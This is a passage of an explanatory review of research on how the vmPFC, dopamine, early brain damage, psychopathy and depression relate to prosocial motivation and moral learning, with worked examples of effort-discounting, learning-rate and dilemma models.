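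Researchers can't damage a healthy brain on purpose, so they study people who have lost brain tissue through illness, most often after a burst blood vessel. If patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) help less than patients with damage elsewhere, the vmPFC probably contributes to helping. Comparing the two groups of patients is essential because people with a serious brain injury can also lose a job or a marriage, which could itself change how they treat strangers. Researchers can also use drugs to compare the same person with more dopamine and with less, which removes most of the differences between people.

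Studies of brain damage are hard to interpret because researchers rarely know how generous a patient was before the injury, and bleeding tends to destroy neighbouring regions together. Drug studies can show that dopamine affects helping, but not where in the brain it does so, because a drug reaches the whole brain.

### Working for a stranger

Money games are a poor way to test these patients. Players give from their own winnings, so a patient who gives less may care less about other people or more about money. Patricia Lockwood, Matthew Apps and their colleagues avoid this problem with a task in which helping takes effort.

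Participants first squeeze a handle as hard as they can, so that the effort can be scaled to their own strength. On each trial they choose between resting for one credit and working for two to ten credits. To work, they must squeeze at between 30 and 70 per cent of their maximum for at least one second out of three. The credits turn into money, which goes to the participant on half the trials and to a stranger on the other half. The participant has seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from behind a door. The stranger is really a member of the research team. Participants believe that the stranger knows nothing about the task, so they can't expect thanks or a favour in return.

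Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*, gave the task to 38 healthy young adults. They accepted 79 per cent of the offers to work for themselves and 54 per cent of the offers to work for the stranger. Of the formulas the researchers compared, this one described most people's choices best:

value of working = credits − K × effort²

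Effort runs from level 2 (30 per cent of maximum strength) to level 6 (70 per cent), and K measures how heavily effort counts against the credits. The formula squares effort, so each extra level subtracts more value than the one before. Resting is always worth 1. The median K was 0.07 when people worked for themselves and 0.15 when they worked for the stranger.

Take an offer of 4 credits for the stranger. At effort level 4, working is worth 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1.6, which is more than resting, so a typical participant should work. One level higher, the answer changes:

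For the stranger: 4 − 0.15 × 25 = 0.25, so rest

For oneself: 4 − 0.07 × 25 = 2.25, so work

Anyone whose K is above 0.12 should turn down 4 credits at level 5. But people sometimes pick the option they value less, so the model includes a second number to account for this, as the learning models do.

A higher K for strangers could mean that effort feels worse when someone else benefits, or that a stranger's credits matter less. Both would give the same result in the formula. If people dislike effort equally whoever benefits, but care about a stranger's credit only 47 per cent as much as their own, their preferences are the same as if K were divided by 0.47, which raises it from 0.07 to 0.15. Lockwood and colleagues tried models that gave the credits a weight of their own, but they either fitted worse or gave unreliable estimates.

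The gap is well established, and *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* found it again in healthy people. It also found that when a large reward was at stake, hard work strengthened people's response to rewards for themselves and weakened their response to rewards for someone else. If that response helps make people repeat an action, effortful kindness will be harder to reinforce than effortful self-interest.

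### Less help after vmPFC damage

Most earlier studies of vmPFC damage had fewer than ten patients, and their results conflicted. Some found patients less generous, less trustworthy and more likely to reject unfair offers. In moral dilemmas, patients were unusually willing to cause harm to get a better overall result. Another study found patients more willing than usual to cooperate with a group.

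In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) gave the effort task to 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people of similar age. The patients with vmPFC damage earned about 27 per cent fewer credits for the stranger than the healthy participants did, and 24 per cent fewer than the other patients. They earned about as many credits for themselves as the other two groups did.

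In the formula, K for the stranger was about 2.2 times as high after vmPFC damage as after damage elsewhere, while K for oneself was almost identical in the two groups. Multiplying the young adults' K of 0.15 by 2.2 gives 0.33. Someone with that K would refuse even 6 credits for a stranger at level 4 (6 − 0.33 × 16 ≈ 0.7), an offer that someone with a K of 0.15 would easily accept.

The patients with vmPFC damage also failed more often to squeeze hard enough after they had agreed to help. They succeeded on 95 per cent of trials when working for themselves but 87 per cent when working for the stranger, while healthy people succeeded about 97 per cent of the time in both cases. Weak hands can't explain this, since the patients usually squeezed hard enough when working for themselves. However, the force they exerted, a related measure, did not differ significantly from that of the other patients,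 so brain damage in general may account for part of the effect.

On average, people with vmPFC damage had lost some of their willingness to work for someone else's benefit. The results mostly contradict the explanation that rewards in general meant less to them. All three groups worked more when more credits were on offer, and vmPFC damage made no significant difference to the size of that increase.

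Because the vmPFC is a large area, Lockwood and colleagues also mapped which parts of it mattered. They divided the brain into small cubes and, for each cube, compared patients with damage there to patients without it. Patients with damage near the midline, including the sgACC, were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Patients with damage further to the side showed the opposite pattern, discounting the stranger's rewards less and their own rewards more than other vmPFC patients did.

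The opposite effects may explain why small studies disagreed, since a group of six patients could easily contain mostly one kind of damage. They also make it hard to argue that vmPFC damage simply reduces kindness. However, the finding about the side regions comes from comparisons among only 25 people, and it doesn't show that damage made anyone more helpful than before. In the mapping, damage to some areas did weaken the response to larger rewards, and these areas overlapped with both the midline and the side regions. Reduced sensitivity to reward may therefore contribute to the loss of helping in some patients, even though it doesn't explain the average effect.

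### Good and bad surprises

The effort task shows participants everything they need to know, so it tests motivation without learning. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* tested learning with the two-symbol game that people play for themselves, for a stranger or for no one. It compared 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people.

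When playing for the stranger, the patients with vmPFC damage chose the better symbol 57 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The result was close enough to significance that some of them had probably learned a little. In every other condition, all three groups did clearly better than chance.

In all groups, the best-fitting model had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. In an example with invented numbers, two players start with a value of 0.5 for a symbol, which then wins twice, loses once and wins again. The first player has a learning rate of 0.3 for both kinds of surprise. The second has 0.15 for good surprises and 0.45 for bad ones.

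| Outcome | Value for the first player | Value for the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Win | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Win | 0.67 | 0.45 |

After three wins in four tries, the second player values the symbol less than at the start, because the one failure lowered its value more than the three wins raised it. Such a player will often abandon a choice that is helping someone.

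Patients with vmPFC damage differed from both control groups. They learned less from good surprises when playing for the stranger than for no one, and more from bad surprises when playing for the stranger than for themselves. Damage to the sgACC was associated with both changes. For good surprises, the area linked to the change overlapped with the one where Lockwood, Apps and colleagues had found prediction errors for other people's rewards in healthy brains in 2016. The injuries suggest that people need the sgACC for this kind of learning. Damage higher up in the anterior cingulate cortex affected only learning from bad surprises. Monkeys with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex couldn't learn to prefer rewarding another monkey over rewarding no one, which supports a role for this wider area.

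The patients learned less well for the stranger than for no one, whereas simple indifference would have made them learn equally well for both. They also didn't learn better for themselves than for no one, as both control groups did. So the damage affected learning for oneself too, perhaps by reducing how much more motivating real money was than points, but it affected learning for others more.

The three groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about empathy. If the patients answered accurately, they still felt for other people but were worse at learning what would benefit them. But their answers may have been inaccurate, because people with vmPFC damage often have little insight into how their behaviour affects others, and a questionnaire measures what people believe about themselves.

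The effort and learning studies shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. Both recruited patients from the same database of 453 people, and each tested its participants on several tasks in a single session, so many patients probably took part in both. Most had bled from a blood vessel, which tends to damage the same neighbouring areas across patients and makes it harder to tell which area mattered. The studies do establish that scans of healthy people had identified the right general area.

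### Dopamine and effort in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, and its standard treatment is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. In *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, Talbot, Cutler and colleagues (2025) gave 37 patients the effort task on two different days. On one day the patients took their medication as usual. On the other they skipped their morning dose and did the task 8 to 14 hours after their last one. Forty-two healthy people of similar age did the task once.

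Patients preferred working for themselves over working for the stranger on both days, but medication narrowed the gap (an odds ratio of 0.74, where 1 would mean no change). On average, they seemed to become more willing to work for the stranger, especially when the work was hard, while their willingness to work for themselves stayed about the same. Talbot and colleagues found a significant change in the gap, but not in willingness to work for either person when they tested each separately.

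Better movement can't easily explain the result. Medication helped patients squeeze harder at the higher levels, but they succeeded on about 95 per cent of trials with or without it, and easier squeezing should have helped them work for themselves as well as for others. The order of the sessions is more of a concern, because patients who started without medication showed a larger effect than those who started with it, though the overall effect remained after the researchers adjusted for order. The patients also knew whether they had taken their tablets, because the study used no placebo.

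The patients' choices did not differ significantly from those of healthy people, on medication or off it. If helping depended closely on dopamine, the patients should have helped less, because they had lost much of theirs. But skipping a dose doesn't remove all the benefit of treatment, and Parkinson's disease usually harms the dopamine supply to the dorsal striatum earlier and more severely than the supply to the ventral striatum, so this may have been a weak test of what losing dopamine does. The patients also scored higher than the healthy group on emotional empathy, which could have offset a loss of motivation. The study shows that extra dopamine can make people more likely to help, but it doesn't show that losing dopamine makes them selfish.

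### Reckless generosity

Some patients on dopamine drugs give away more money than they can afford. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* (Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues, 2021) describes three men seen at one Swiss hospital within 18 months. One gave three asylum seekers more than 15,000 Swiss francs and overdrew his accounts. Another, a taxi driver, drove customers for free and lent some of them thousands of francs. The third gave his massage therapist about 2.9 million francs over four years and nearly lost his home.

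All three had taken dopamine agonists, drugs that act on neurons as dopamine does. The first two men's generosity faded after doctors reduced the agonist or replaced it with levodopa. The third man's lasted five months after he stopped taking the drug. Another team had reported three similar cases in 2010, and those patients also improved after reducing or stopping the drug. The timing makes it likely that the drugs caused the behaviour, although we can't tell from six cases how often it happens.

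It is less clear that the drugs made these men care more about others. Each described feeling sorry for the people he helped, so compassion may well have played a part. But the taxi driver said he hadn't wanted to lend the money and couldn't refuse. The third man continued partly because he hoped to get his money back, as a losing gambler might. The generosity also came with other changes, such as elevated mood, binge eating, reckless share trading or a stronger sex drive. A drug that made people pursue whatever caught their attention, or stopped them from resisting requests, would make them generous if they were surrounded by people in need, but it would also make them gamble if they lived near a casino.

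Dulled disappointment is another possible explanation. In a trust game, Parkinson's patients with impulse problems seemed less bothered than others when a partner failed to return their trust. Someone who is barely bothered when a gift brings nothing back or a loan goes unpaid has less reason to stop giving or lending.

### Dopamine drugs in healthy people

If dopamine simply made people kinder, drugs that raise it should make healthy people share more, and drugs that block it should make them share less. The experiments don't show this. Amstutz and colleagues and Talbot and colleagues between them describe four different results:

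| Drug | Usual effect on dopamine | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolcapone | Slows its breakdown | People chose more equal splits but didn't share more overall |
| Pramipexole | Imitates it | Women gave less to people close to them and more to distant ones |
| Levodopa | Raises it | People became more willing to earn money by causing others pain |
| Amisulpride | Blocks it | With people close to them, women shared less and men shared more |

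The results may conflict less than they seem to, because each experiment used a single dose, and some measured sharing while others measured harm. A single dose can't reproduce reckless generosity, which develops over months. Still, the results don't all fit a simple rule that more dopamine makes people kinder.

A looser account would fit better. Dopamine might make people more willing to act for whatever goal is most prominent, whether that is a stranger's bonus, an equal split or their own profit. On this account, the Parkinson's patients worked harder for the stranger because that was the goal the task gave them, and levodopa made people more willing to cause pain because they were offered money for it. But the account can be adapted to fit almost any result, which makes it hard to test. It also doesn't explain why medication had so little effect on patients' willingness to work for themselves.

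### Damage in early childhood

The patients in the effort and learning studies grew up with intact brains and learned what their families and schools taught about right and wrong decades before their injuries. Their results are therefore better evidence about how people act on concern for others than about how they acquire it. To study how people acquire it, researchers need people whose brains were damaged before moral learning began.

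In 1999 a team at the University of Iowa described two such people. A car had run over one of them when she was 15 months old. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the other's brain when he was three months old. Both had damage to the front of the brain, normal intelligence, and attentive, college-educated parents whose other children behaved normally. By early adulthood both stole, lied and sometimes attacked people, and neither showed guilt. From the age of three, the woman had hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she lived in treatment centres that rewarded good conduct with privileges, but this didn't help either.

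The Iowa team had studied more than 25 people who suffered similar damage as adults. These patients often made disastrous decisions, but they could still state the social rules and reason about moral problems in a laboratory, and they rarely stole or attacked anyone. Unlike them, the two patients injured in infancy reasoned poorly about moral problems. They treated moral dilemmas mainly as a question of how to avoid punishment, as a typical ten-year-old might.

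Later cases are broadly consistent with this. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy, B.W., whose left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth. B.W. manipulated friends into stealing for him, set fires and attacked his father from behind with a wrench. His parents were caring, and his siblings had no such problems. His parents said he had a "cause and effect problem", because he would repeat an offence the day after they punished him for it. A programme of rewards for good behaviour worked poorly. Boes and colleagues contrast him with two adults who were injured later in life. Their injuries were similar to his in size and position, but their everyday behaviour changed little or not at all.

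The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes a study in which people with early vmPFC damage made more self-serving judgements that broke moral rules or harmed others. One of them saw nothing wrong with lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss. The review *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two studies in which earlier damage had milder effects on general thinking but worse effects on social and moral reasoning. Young brains usually recover better from injury, and children can often learn to speak even after losing much of the left side of the brain. The worse social and moral reasoning after early damage therefore suggests that other regions can't easily take over the vmPFC's role in moral learning.

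A person may therefore need the vmPFC more to acquire morality than to keep it. Someone injured at 50 can draw on decades of knowledge and habit stored in other parts of the brain, while someone injured at one has little of either. This fits the external reinforcement account well, because children who learned nothing from punishment and reward grew up without the conduct these usually teach. The Iowa team proposed much the same explanation. The pattern also fits the inborn reward account. If the damage had removed the response that makes another child's tears unpleasant, scolding would have had no such response to strengthen.

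These cases are harder to explain by teaching and reasoning. The children heard the same rules and reasons as their brothers and sisters and were bright enough to understand them, so instruction was not enough. B.W. had learned at least part of what his parents taught him, but it didn't restrain him. Like his siblings, he judged moral offences such as hurting someone to be worse than breaches of convention. He gave pain as the reason not to punch a person in the face, although his reason not to break a playground swing was that he might get detention. The damage seems to have left him knowing that pain matters without being moved by it, much as it does in adults, and the same question arises on a larger scale with psychopathy.

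The damage may also have worked in a way less specific to morality. B.W. and the two Iowa patients failed to learn in a card game in which the decks with the biggest immediate wins lose money over time. A child who can't connect today's choice with next week's result will be hard to discipline and bad at keeping friends, and will miss much of what friendship teaches. Such a child could grow up callous even if the vmPFC had no special role in morality.

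All these conclusions rest on very few people. In 2011, Boes and colleagues could find only a handful of reports on adults with early damage of this kind, and one on children. According to *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, most of the known patients were four or younger when the damage occurred, which leaves little evidence about when in childhood the vmPFC matters most. The damage also varied from case to case. One of the two Iowa patients had lost tissue on both sides of the brain and the other only on the right, while B.W.'s malformation was on the left. B.W. also had epilepsy and abnormal cells in the amygdala. Above all, a child with the same damage who grew up honest and considerate would have had little reason to see a neurologist, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often early damage prevents moral development.

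## What do psychopathy and depression show about reward and morality?

Doctors have described only a handful of people with vmPFC damage since infancy, but psychopathy and depression are common enough to study in larger groups. Both also seem to offer a test of whether morality depends on reward. The evidence mostly goes against two predictions of the idea that moral concern rests on reward in general. The first is that people with psychopathy, many of whom treat others badly, should respond weakly to reward. The second is that people with depression, many of whom get little pleasure from anything, should care less about right and wrong.

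Psychopathy is a set of personality traits. Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, list four kinds: manipulating and deceiving people, lacking empathy and guilt, living impulsively, and behaving antisocially. Researchers often group the first two as emotional traits and the last two as impulsive-antisocial traits. The main American manual of mental disorders doesn't include psychopathy as a diagnosis, as Pauli and Lockwood (2022) explain in *The computational psychiatry of antisocial behaviour and psychopathy*. It includes antisocial personality disorder for adults and conduct disorder mainly for children and teenagers. Both diagnoses depend more on what people do than on what they feel, so someone can have either without being especially callous.

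Anhedonia, a core symptom of depression, is a loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy. It isn't simply a loss of reward. *From movement to motivation* reports that many research tasks can't show whether someone learns slowly from rewards or values them less. Depression can also bring exhaustion, hopelessness and guilt, any of which might change how people treat others.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations of psychopathy. The first is that people with psychopathy learn poorly from punishments such as scolding and prison. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* (Brazil, Hunt and colleagues, 2013) describes how poor learning from reward and punishment could lead to poor social learning and a lack of morality, as the external reinforcement account would predict. The second is that rewards attract people with psychopathy so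 strongly that they disregard the harm to others. This would favour none of the three accounts of morality, because greed can overpower a moral motive whatever its origin. The third is that other people's distress doesn't trouble them, which fits the inborn reward account best.

### Learning when not to respond

Researchers usually test learning from punishment with the passive avoidance task. Participants see numbers or shapes one at a time and decide whether to press a button for each. Pressing for some items wins money or points, pressing for others loses them, and participants have to find out which are which. Someone who keeps pressing for the losing items has apparently failed to learn from punishment.

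In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken reported that psychopathic people were worse than others at avoiding responses that brought electric shocks. They also sweated less when a signal warned of a shock, which suggested that they felt less fear. But a later study found no deficit in avoidance when mistakes cost money instead.

Joseph Newman and David Kosson studied this in 60 male prisoners in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986). When participants could win money by pressing for some numbers and lose it by pressing for others, the psychopathic prisoners pressed for losing numbers more often than the other prisoners did. When participants could only lose money, the psychopathic prisoners did as well as the rest, so they could learn from punishment, at least when they weren't also pursuing a reward. Newman and colleagues concluded that people with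 psychopathy have trouble noticing a reason to stop once they are focused on a goal.

In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) tested Newman's theory by combining 94 samples totalling 7,340 participants. Psychopathy correlated with the predicted difficulty at 0.20, so it accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in that difficulty. Even this may be too high, because they found signs that studies with negative results had gone unpublished. They also concluded that the theory conflicts with several well-replicated findings about psychopathy.

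Results for passive avoidance itself are not always clear either. In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, violent offenders tended to make more wrong presses than non-offenders, whether or not they had psychopathy, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2,000 had no detectable effect on errors in any group.

A count of wrong presses can also mislead, because someone may press too often for reasons unrelated to learning. Pauli, Brazil and colleagues (2025), in *Conduct disorder is associated with heightened action initiation*, used a computational model to separate poor learning from a general readiness to press. They studied 1,418 young people from 11 European countries, 676 of whom had conduct disorder. Those with conduct disorder had lower learning rates for punishment but normal ones for reward. They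 were also readier to act whatever the outcomes had been, which explains some of their errors. This is the strongest evidence of a deficit in learning from punishment, though it concerns conduct disorder and not psychopathy specifically.

Modelling gave a more puzzling result in Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*. The first experiment compared 21 students who scored high on emotional psychopathic traits with 22 who scored low. The groups made similar numbers of errors, and their learning rates after losing money were almost identical, at 0.16 and 0.15. But after avoiding a loss, the high-scoring group had a learning rate of 0.33, compared with 0.49 in the low-scoring group.

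Suppose a student expects an action to cost money, a value of −1, but it costs nothing, an outcome of 0. The prediction error is +1, so the value rises to −0.67 at the lower learning rate and −0.51 at the higher one. The high-scoring students had the lower rate, so they were slower to learn that an action was safe, which is different from failing to learn from punishment. In a second experiment with 55 students, the effect appeared only among those with low scores for impulsive traits.

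Brain scans add little certainty. In *Altered Neural Responses to Punishment Learning in Conduct Disorder*, Elster, Pauli and colleagues (2025) scanned 75 young people with conduct disorder and 99 without it. A whole-brain comparison showed no difference between the groups. An analysis of selected regions found an unusual pattern in the insula during learning from losses, but not from gains. An earlier meta-analysis of antisocial behaviour had found no significant differences in the regions important for this kind of learning.

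Elster and colleagues recruited their participants from the same European project as Pauli and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent. About half of the participants with conduct disorder in the scanning study also had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and a third had depression. Eleven took methylphenidate, which raises dopamine. The conduct disorder group had an average IQ of 92, compared with 104 in the other group. Any of these differences could affect how people learn.

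### Fearing a punishment without learning from it

Someone who doesn't change after punishment may not mind it, may want the reward more, or may not realise which action brought the punishment on. Observers can rarely tell these explanations apart in a child. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) separated them in 48 rats in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*.

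The rats first learned to press two levers for food. Then, about once a minute, pressing one lever triggered a ten-second tone or flashing light that ended in a foot shock. The other lever triggered a harmless signal. Over six daily sessions, 15 rats learned to avoid the shock lever, while the other 33 mostly did not.

Both groups reduced their pressing by about the same amount while the warning signal was on, so the insensitive rats did fear the shock. They also hadn't worked harder for food beforehand, which is evidence against a stronger appetite for reward. They pressed slightly less on both levers, much as rats do when shocks come regardless of their behaviour. Most likely, they hadn't connected the shocks with their own pressing. The connection was hard to detect because most presses brought no shock.

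By analogy, a child may dread being punished and still learn nothing from it. This may have been true of B.W., the boy born with an abnormal vmPFC. If this is the problem, harsher punishment would mostly add fear, but telling the child exactly which act led to the punishment might help. This is consistent with the external reinforcement account, but reinforcement would then depend on the child's understanding as well as on the parents' rewards and punishments.

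Psychopathy may involve a different problem. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* (Geurts, von Borries and colleagues, 2022) found that signals of something unpleasant held back behaviour less in offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies. In the insensitive rats, such signals worked normally. Young people with conduct disorder seem to fall in between. According to the *Annual Research Review* on mental disorders in children and adolescents, they are poor at learning which signals predict something unpleasant, but most studies find that their bodies react normally to the event itself.

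The same review describes a study in which children who showed weak learning of this kind at the age of three committed more crimes as adults. Prison and drug use might cause weak learning in adult offenders, but they can't have caused it in these children. The weak learning could still be a marker of another difference in the brain, so the finding doesn't prove that the children went on to commit more crimes because punishment taught them too little.

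### The pull of reward

For *Mesolimbic dopamine reward system hypersensitivity in individuals with psychopathic traits*, Buckholtz, Treadway and colleagues (2010) gave 30 volunteers amphetamine, which makes neurons release dopamine, and estimated the release with positron emission tomography. People with more impulsive-antisocial traits released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. If a general loss of reward caused psychopathy, reward regions should instead respond weakly.

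In a functional MRI study of 24 volunteers, the same impulsive-antisocial traits correlated at 0.63 with the response of the right nucleus accumbens when participants expected to win money. The emotional traits did not correlate with it (−0.02). Neither set of traits predicted the response when participants received the money, so the result concerns the anticipation of reward, not enjoyment. With so few people, the true correlation for the impulsive-antisocial traits could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. But the volunteers had no history of drug abuse, which is a common confound in this research.

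Later studies often found stronger reward responses too, but they differ on which psychopathic traits are linked to these responses. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes one study that links the responses mainly to the emotional traits, another that links them to the impulsive-antisocial traits, and a third that links them to both. In contrast, *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making* reports less activity in the right ventral striatum in people with higher psychopathy scores, who also took more risks.

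Stronger reward responses don't necessarily lead to crime. In an interview with OUPblog, the psychiatrist Dirk Geurts described a comparison of 14 convicted patients with psychopathy and 20 people who weren't criminals, half of whom also had high psychopathy scores. The reward response was stronger in people with high scores, whether or not they were criminals. Something else must have kept some of them from crime, perhaps better self-control. *Neural correlates of aggression in personality disorders* describes a study of 49 prisoners in which higher psychopathy scores went with a weaker connection between the nucleus accumbens and the vmPFC. Those with a weaker connection also had more convictions.

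Comparing prisoners with the general public can mislead, because the groups usually differ in much more than psychopathy. *Impaired striatal glutamate/GABA regulation in violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder* found altered brain chemistry in the striatum of violent offenders, but it was similar in those with and without psychopathy. The standard psychopathy checklist for prisoners also counts a varied criminal record towards the score, so scores inevitably correlate somewhat with convictions. Questionnaires avoid this problem, but they rely on honest answers, and respondents may be practised at lying.

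On balance, the scans are good evidence that psychopathy is not a general loss of response to reward. They don't show that an excessive response explains callousness, since Buckholtz and colleagues found no link between reward response and the emotional traits of psychopathy. A strong desire can tempt someone to steal, but it doesn't explain a lack of guilt afterwards.

### Other people's distress

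A lack of concern would explain the missing guilt more directly. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* asked participants to imagine someone else in physical pain. The researchers interpret their results as showing that people with psychopathy feel less aroused and less concerned than others do. In participants with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy, activity in the ventral striatum also rose more, and the researchers suggest that they may enjoy other people's pain. This is a reverse inference, from brain activity to a feeling, and activity in the ventral striatum is weak evidence of pleasure.

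Low concern also affects behaviour. Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019) found that people with more psychopathic traits were less trustworthy and less inclined to avoid guilt (*Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*). In trust experiments, guilt aversion usually means unwillingness to let down someone who is counting on you.

If a child isn't troubled by other people's distress, the punishment for hurting someone has to come from adults, and adults miss most of what children do. This could explain the results of a 1997 study by Frances Wootton and colleagues. Among children without marked callous traits, those with less effective parents had more conduct problems. Children with callous traits had many conduct problems whatever the quality of their parenting. The result suggests that parents' rewards and punishments affect most children, but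 that the effect depends on something about the child.

Callous children may lack concern for others or the ability to learn from punishment of any kind, and they may well lack both. The inborn reward account has the advantage of explaining why callousness goes with indifference to victims in particular, and not just with a failure to learn what gets people into trouble. But most studies measure concern in adults or older children. Low concern at those ages doesn't prove that it was missing from birth, because years of neglect or conflict could have weakened a response that was once normal.

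### Do people with psychopathy know moral rules?

According to the teaching and reasoning account, people with psychopathy might behave badly because they never learned the rules. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked a small group of psychopathic offenders about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. The psychopathic offenders treated both as wrong regardless of any rule. They may not have understood the difference, or they may have wanted to appear reformed.

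In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of the test in which they told them beforehand how many of the acts counted as moral offences, so calling every act wrong would not help. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although IQ and some individual psychopathic traits were related to performance. Most people with psychopathy therefore probably know which acts others consider morally wrong.

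People with psychopathic traits can also learn from what others tell them. Driessen and colleagues asked 86 adults to predict the colour of a card after watching a video of an adviser, who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. Participants with more psychopathic traits took the advice as often as anyone else, but they made more mistakes when the adviser's reliability kept changing (a correlation of −0.24). This was one of many correlations the researchers tested. If psychopathy involves a problem with social learning, it seems subtler than ignoring what others say.

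Moral dilemmas show more about whether people care about the rules they know. People with higher psychopathy scores are more willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five people. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, argue that this choice could come from greater concern for the five, less concern about killing, or a general readiness to act.

Their model separates these explanations by changing the dilemma. In one variant, a man is about to fall from the bridge in front of the trolley, and his death would save the five. The moral norm now favours grabbing his arm, while saving the most lives means doing nothing. Researchers use many such variants to estimate the chance that consequences decide a person's answer (C), the chance that a norm decides if consequences don't (N), and the chance of choosing inaction if neither does (I). For the original footbridge case, the model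 gives:

probability of pushing = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

With invented values of 0.2 for C, 0.4 for N and 0.5 for I, the probability of pushing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. If N falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the probability rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56, even though the person doesn't care any more about the five than before.

Real answers fit this pattern fairly well. In a preregistered study of 443 people in 2022, Dillon Luke, Craig Neumann and Bertram Gawronski found that people with higher psychopathy scores were less sensitive to moral norms, especially if they had strong emotional traits. Psychopathy had no reliable link with sensitivity to consequences. Earlier studies using the same model had found that people with higher scores were also less sensitive to consequences. Neither result suggests that psychopathy makes people care more about the greater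 good.

As with B.W., knowing a rule is not enough to make someone follow it. A defender of the teaching and reasoning account could reply that reasons motivate only people who already care about what the reasons concern, such as other people's pain. That is plausible, but teaching then depends on a concern that must come from somewhere else.

### Depression

Depression offers another way to test the link between reward and morality, because many patients respond weakly to reward without having psychopathic traits. If people help others for the reward, these patients should help less. Hardly anyone has tested this directly.

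Most experiments measure what people will do for their own benefit. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* summarises several studies in which people with anhedonia put less physical effort into earning money. But in *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia*, participants with anhedonia performed about as well as the others, although their liking for the task fell more steeply as it became harder and they rated their own performance as worse. People can evidently keep working even when they enjoy the work less.

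To find out whether anhedonia reduces helping in particular, researchers would need to compare how hard people with anhedonia work for themselves and for a stranger, as the handle-squeezing experiments did with patients who had brain damage or Parkinson's disease.

The few experiments on social decisions don't show depressed people becoming selfish. In a 2010 study of the ultimatum game by Katia Harlé and colleagues, depressed participants felt worse than others about unfair offers but accepted more of them. In 2014, Erdem Pulcu and colleagues scanned 14 people who had recovered from depression and 15 who had never had it while they decided whether to donate to charities. The two groups donated equally often, but donating, compared with receiving money, activated the sgACC more in the recovered group than in the other. None of the recovered participants was taking medication, so drugs can't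 explain the difference. But because they had recovered, the experiment doesn't show what happens while pleasure is low.

Helping might remain rewarding when other things are not. *Understanding the benefits of extrinsic emotion regulation in depression* argues that people with depression may benefit especially from supporting others, because they get so little reward elsewhere. *Using prosocial behavior to safeguard mental health and foster emotional well-being* describes a few earlier studies that linked kind acts to fewer depressive symptoms, though people may simply be kinder on days when they already feel better. If helping does remain rewarding in depression, that reward must be at least partly separate from the reward of winning money.

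### Guilt without pleasure

People with depression can still feel strong guilt when they feel little pleasure. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* (Pulcu, Zahn and Elliott, 2013) reports that about half of patients feel excessive guilt. They may feel guilty about being better off than others, or about events they couldn't control. One study found that even people who had fully recovered felt more of both kinds of guilt than others did, but no more shame. The guilt may have made them vulnerable to depression, or it may be a lasting effect of the illness.

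Pulcu and colleagues describe evidence that guilt makes people more generous, because they want to repair the harm, while shame makes them withdraw. Depression could therefore increase or reduce helping, depending on which emotion is stronger. Guilt and shame are hard to measure separately in depressed people, who are less able than others to distinguish their negative emotions, so some of what questionnaires record as guilt may be general misery.

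This persistence of guilt is strong evidence against the idea that moral concern is just the pleasure of being good. It is weaker evidence against the external reinforcement account, which relies on punishment as well as reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined computational studies and found that patients learned faster from punishment than healthy people did. If guilt is a punishment people learned to expect after doing wrong, it could easily remain strong while the response to reward weakens. An inborn discomfort at other people's suffering could also remain strong, so depression does not favour either reward-based account over the other.

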